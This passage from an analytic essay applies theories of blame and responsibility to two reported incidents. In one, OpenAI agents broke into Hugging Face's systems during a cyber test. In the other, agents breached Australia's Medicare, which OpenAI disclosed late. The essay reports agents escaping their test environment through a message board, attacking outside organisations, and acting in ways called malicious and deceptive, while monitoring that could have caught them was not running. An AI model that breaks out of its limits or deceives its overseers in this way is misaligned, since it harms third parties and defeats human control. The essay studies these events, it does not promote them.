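It is much clearer what OpenAI itself knew. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, the company learnt of the breach in August but told the government only on 10 September, in a message to a publicly listed email address. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney, after Sam Altman, who runs the company, had declined to appear. Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to establish more of the facts before telling the government. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes him as saying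 that staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and so had written to their technical counterparts. People at OpenAI decided to wait, so blame for the delay doesn't depend on whether the agent has a mind.

### Who had to answer

| | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | OpenAI, in its own reports | OpenAI, before a parliamentary committee |
| Apology | OpenAI wrote that the incident should never have occurred | Kwon said sorry to the Australian people |
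| Sanctions | None in these accounts | None at the time of the hearing; the government was considering whether the breach was illegal |
| The agents | OpenAI shut the research model down | No action mentioned |

Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was behind it. Once it knew, its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Strawson thought this kind of judgement lay behind resentment, but Delangue was judging the company's will, not the agents'.

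Kwon called the Australian breach accidental. An employer whose farmhand broke into a neighbour's office might say that she hadn't ordered it, but she would hardly call it an accident. The word fits only if the agent is a tool that malfunctioned. Locking the research model away is consistent with this view, since people who take what Strawson called the objective attitude towards something dangerous would contain it. KBC came closer to blame when it called the Medicare agent "rogue", as did Wijk and colleagues when they called one agent's behaviour malicious and deceptive. But none of the officials or executives in these accounts demanded anything of the agents, or suggested that the agents deserved to suffer for what they had done.

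Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) blames OpenAI for the failure. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, on-call staff traced suspicious activity to agents taking the ExploitGym test and advised that the test need not stop. That advice looks reckless if they realised that the agents might attack outsiders, and was at most negligent if they didn't but should have. OpenAI has published some of the agents' reasoning word for word but says much less about what its staff were thinking. Still, these decisions leave a smaller responsibility gap than Matthias's galloping robot pet did, because people had seen warning signs and could have stopped the test.

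### Ignorance, diminished control and condemnation

Members of the public do sometimes blame the AI itself. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, an opinion article in the journal PNAS, argue that this blame is misdirected but still useful. They hold that AI systems can't be responsible because they lack intention, moral understanding and the capacity for repair. But when people blame an AI, their complaints can help investigators to find the human decisions that went wrong. Killoran and Park sort the complaints into three kinds:

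- ignorance, when people don't understand how the system works ("the system just did it"), which suggests that it isn't transparent enough;
- diminished control, when people feel that the system overruled them ("I was ignored"), which suggests that humans need more authority over it;
- condemnation, when people think that the system crossed a moral or safety line ("the AI is unethical"), which suggests a problem with the standards for its design or use.

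The ignorance here is the blamer's, so it has nothing to do with whether the machine knew what it was doing.

Condemnation fits both incidents best. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the Medicare incident "utterly unacceptable". But she said this at a hearing where OpenAI was answering for both the breach and its silence afterwards, and the taxonomy has no category for anger at a company's silence.

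The concept of diminished control is a poor fit for the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. It suits Killoran and Park's main example, a lawsuit claiming that the insurer UnitedHealth let an algorithm override doctors, a claim the company denies. Nobody at Hugging Face or Medicare had handed a decision to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI did lose control of the agents, and its staff failed to stop them, but the agents had not overruled the staff.

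The agents that broke into Hugging Face had written down what they were doing, often in plain words. OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but it had not been running that monitoring on the tests involved. A lack of transparency was therefore not the main problem, and assuming that it was could mislead investigators.

The taxonomy is meant for complaints about AI from the public, and the accounts of these incidents mostly quote officials and executives, so these mismatches don't refute it. Killoran and Park draw the three kinds from earlier research, but they don't test whether different readers would sort the same complaints the same way.

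They support their claim that AI can't be responsible mainly by saying that these systems optimise mathematical functions rather than moral values. But describing the mathematics doesn't settle what the system represents, any more than describing neurons settles what a person believes.

### Two cases and no comparison

The companies involved wrote or shaped much of the evidence. OpenAI chose which dates the outside researchers could investigate and could remove confidential material from their report. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000. They also say that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their choices about what to write and redact, though they stand by their conclusions. Accounts of the Medicare incident rely heavily on what OpenAI told the government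 and the inquiry.

Unlike the experiment in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, neither incident has a comparison group, so nobody can tell whether Delangue or Briskey would have reacted differently to agents that did not know they were trespassing, or to human contractors who had done the same thing. The transcripts have a similar gap. Tens of thousands of agents took the test, but OpenAI selected nearly all the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the message board, so agents that never found it are largely missing.

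Two cases are also a small sample and may not be typical. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and most of these incidents have had far less attention. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the Medicare breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not sent its email.
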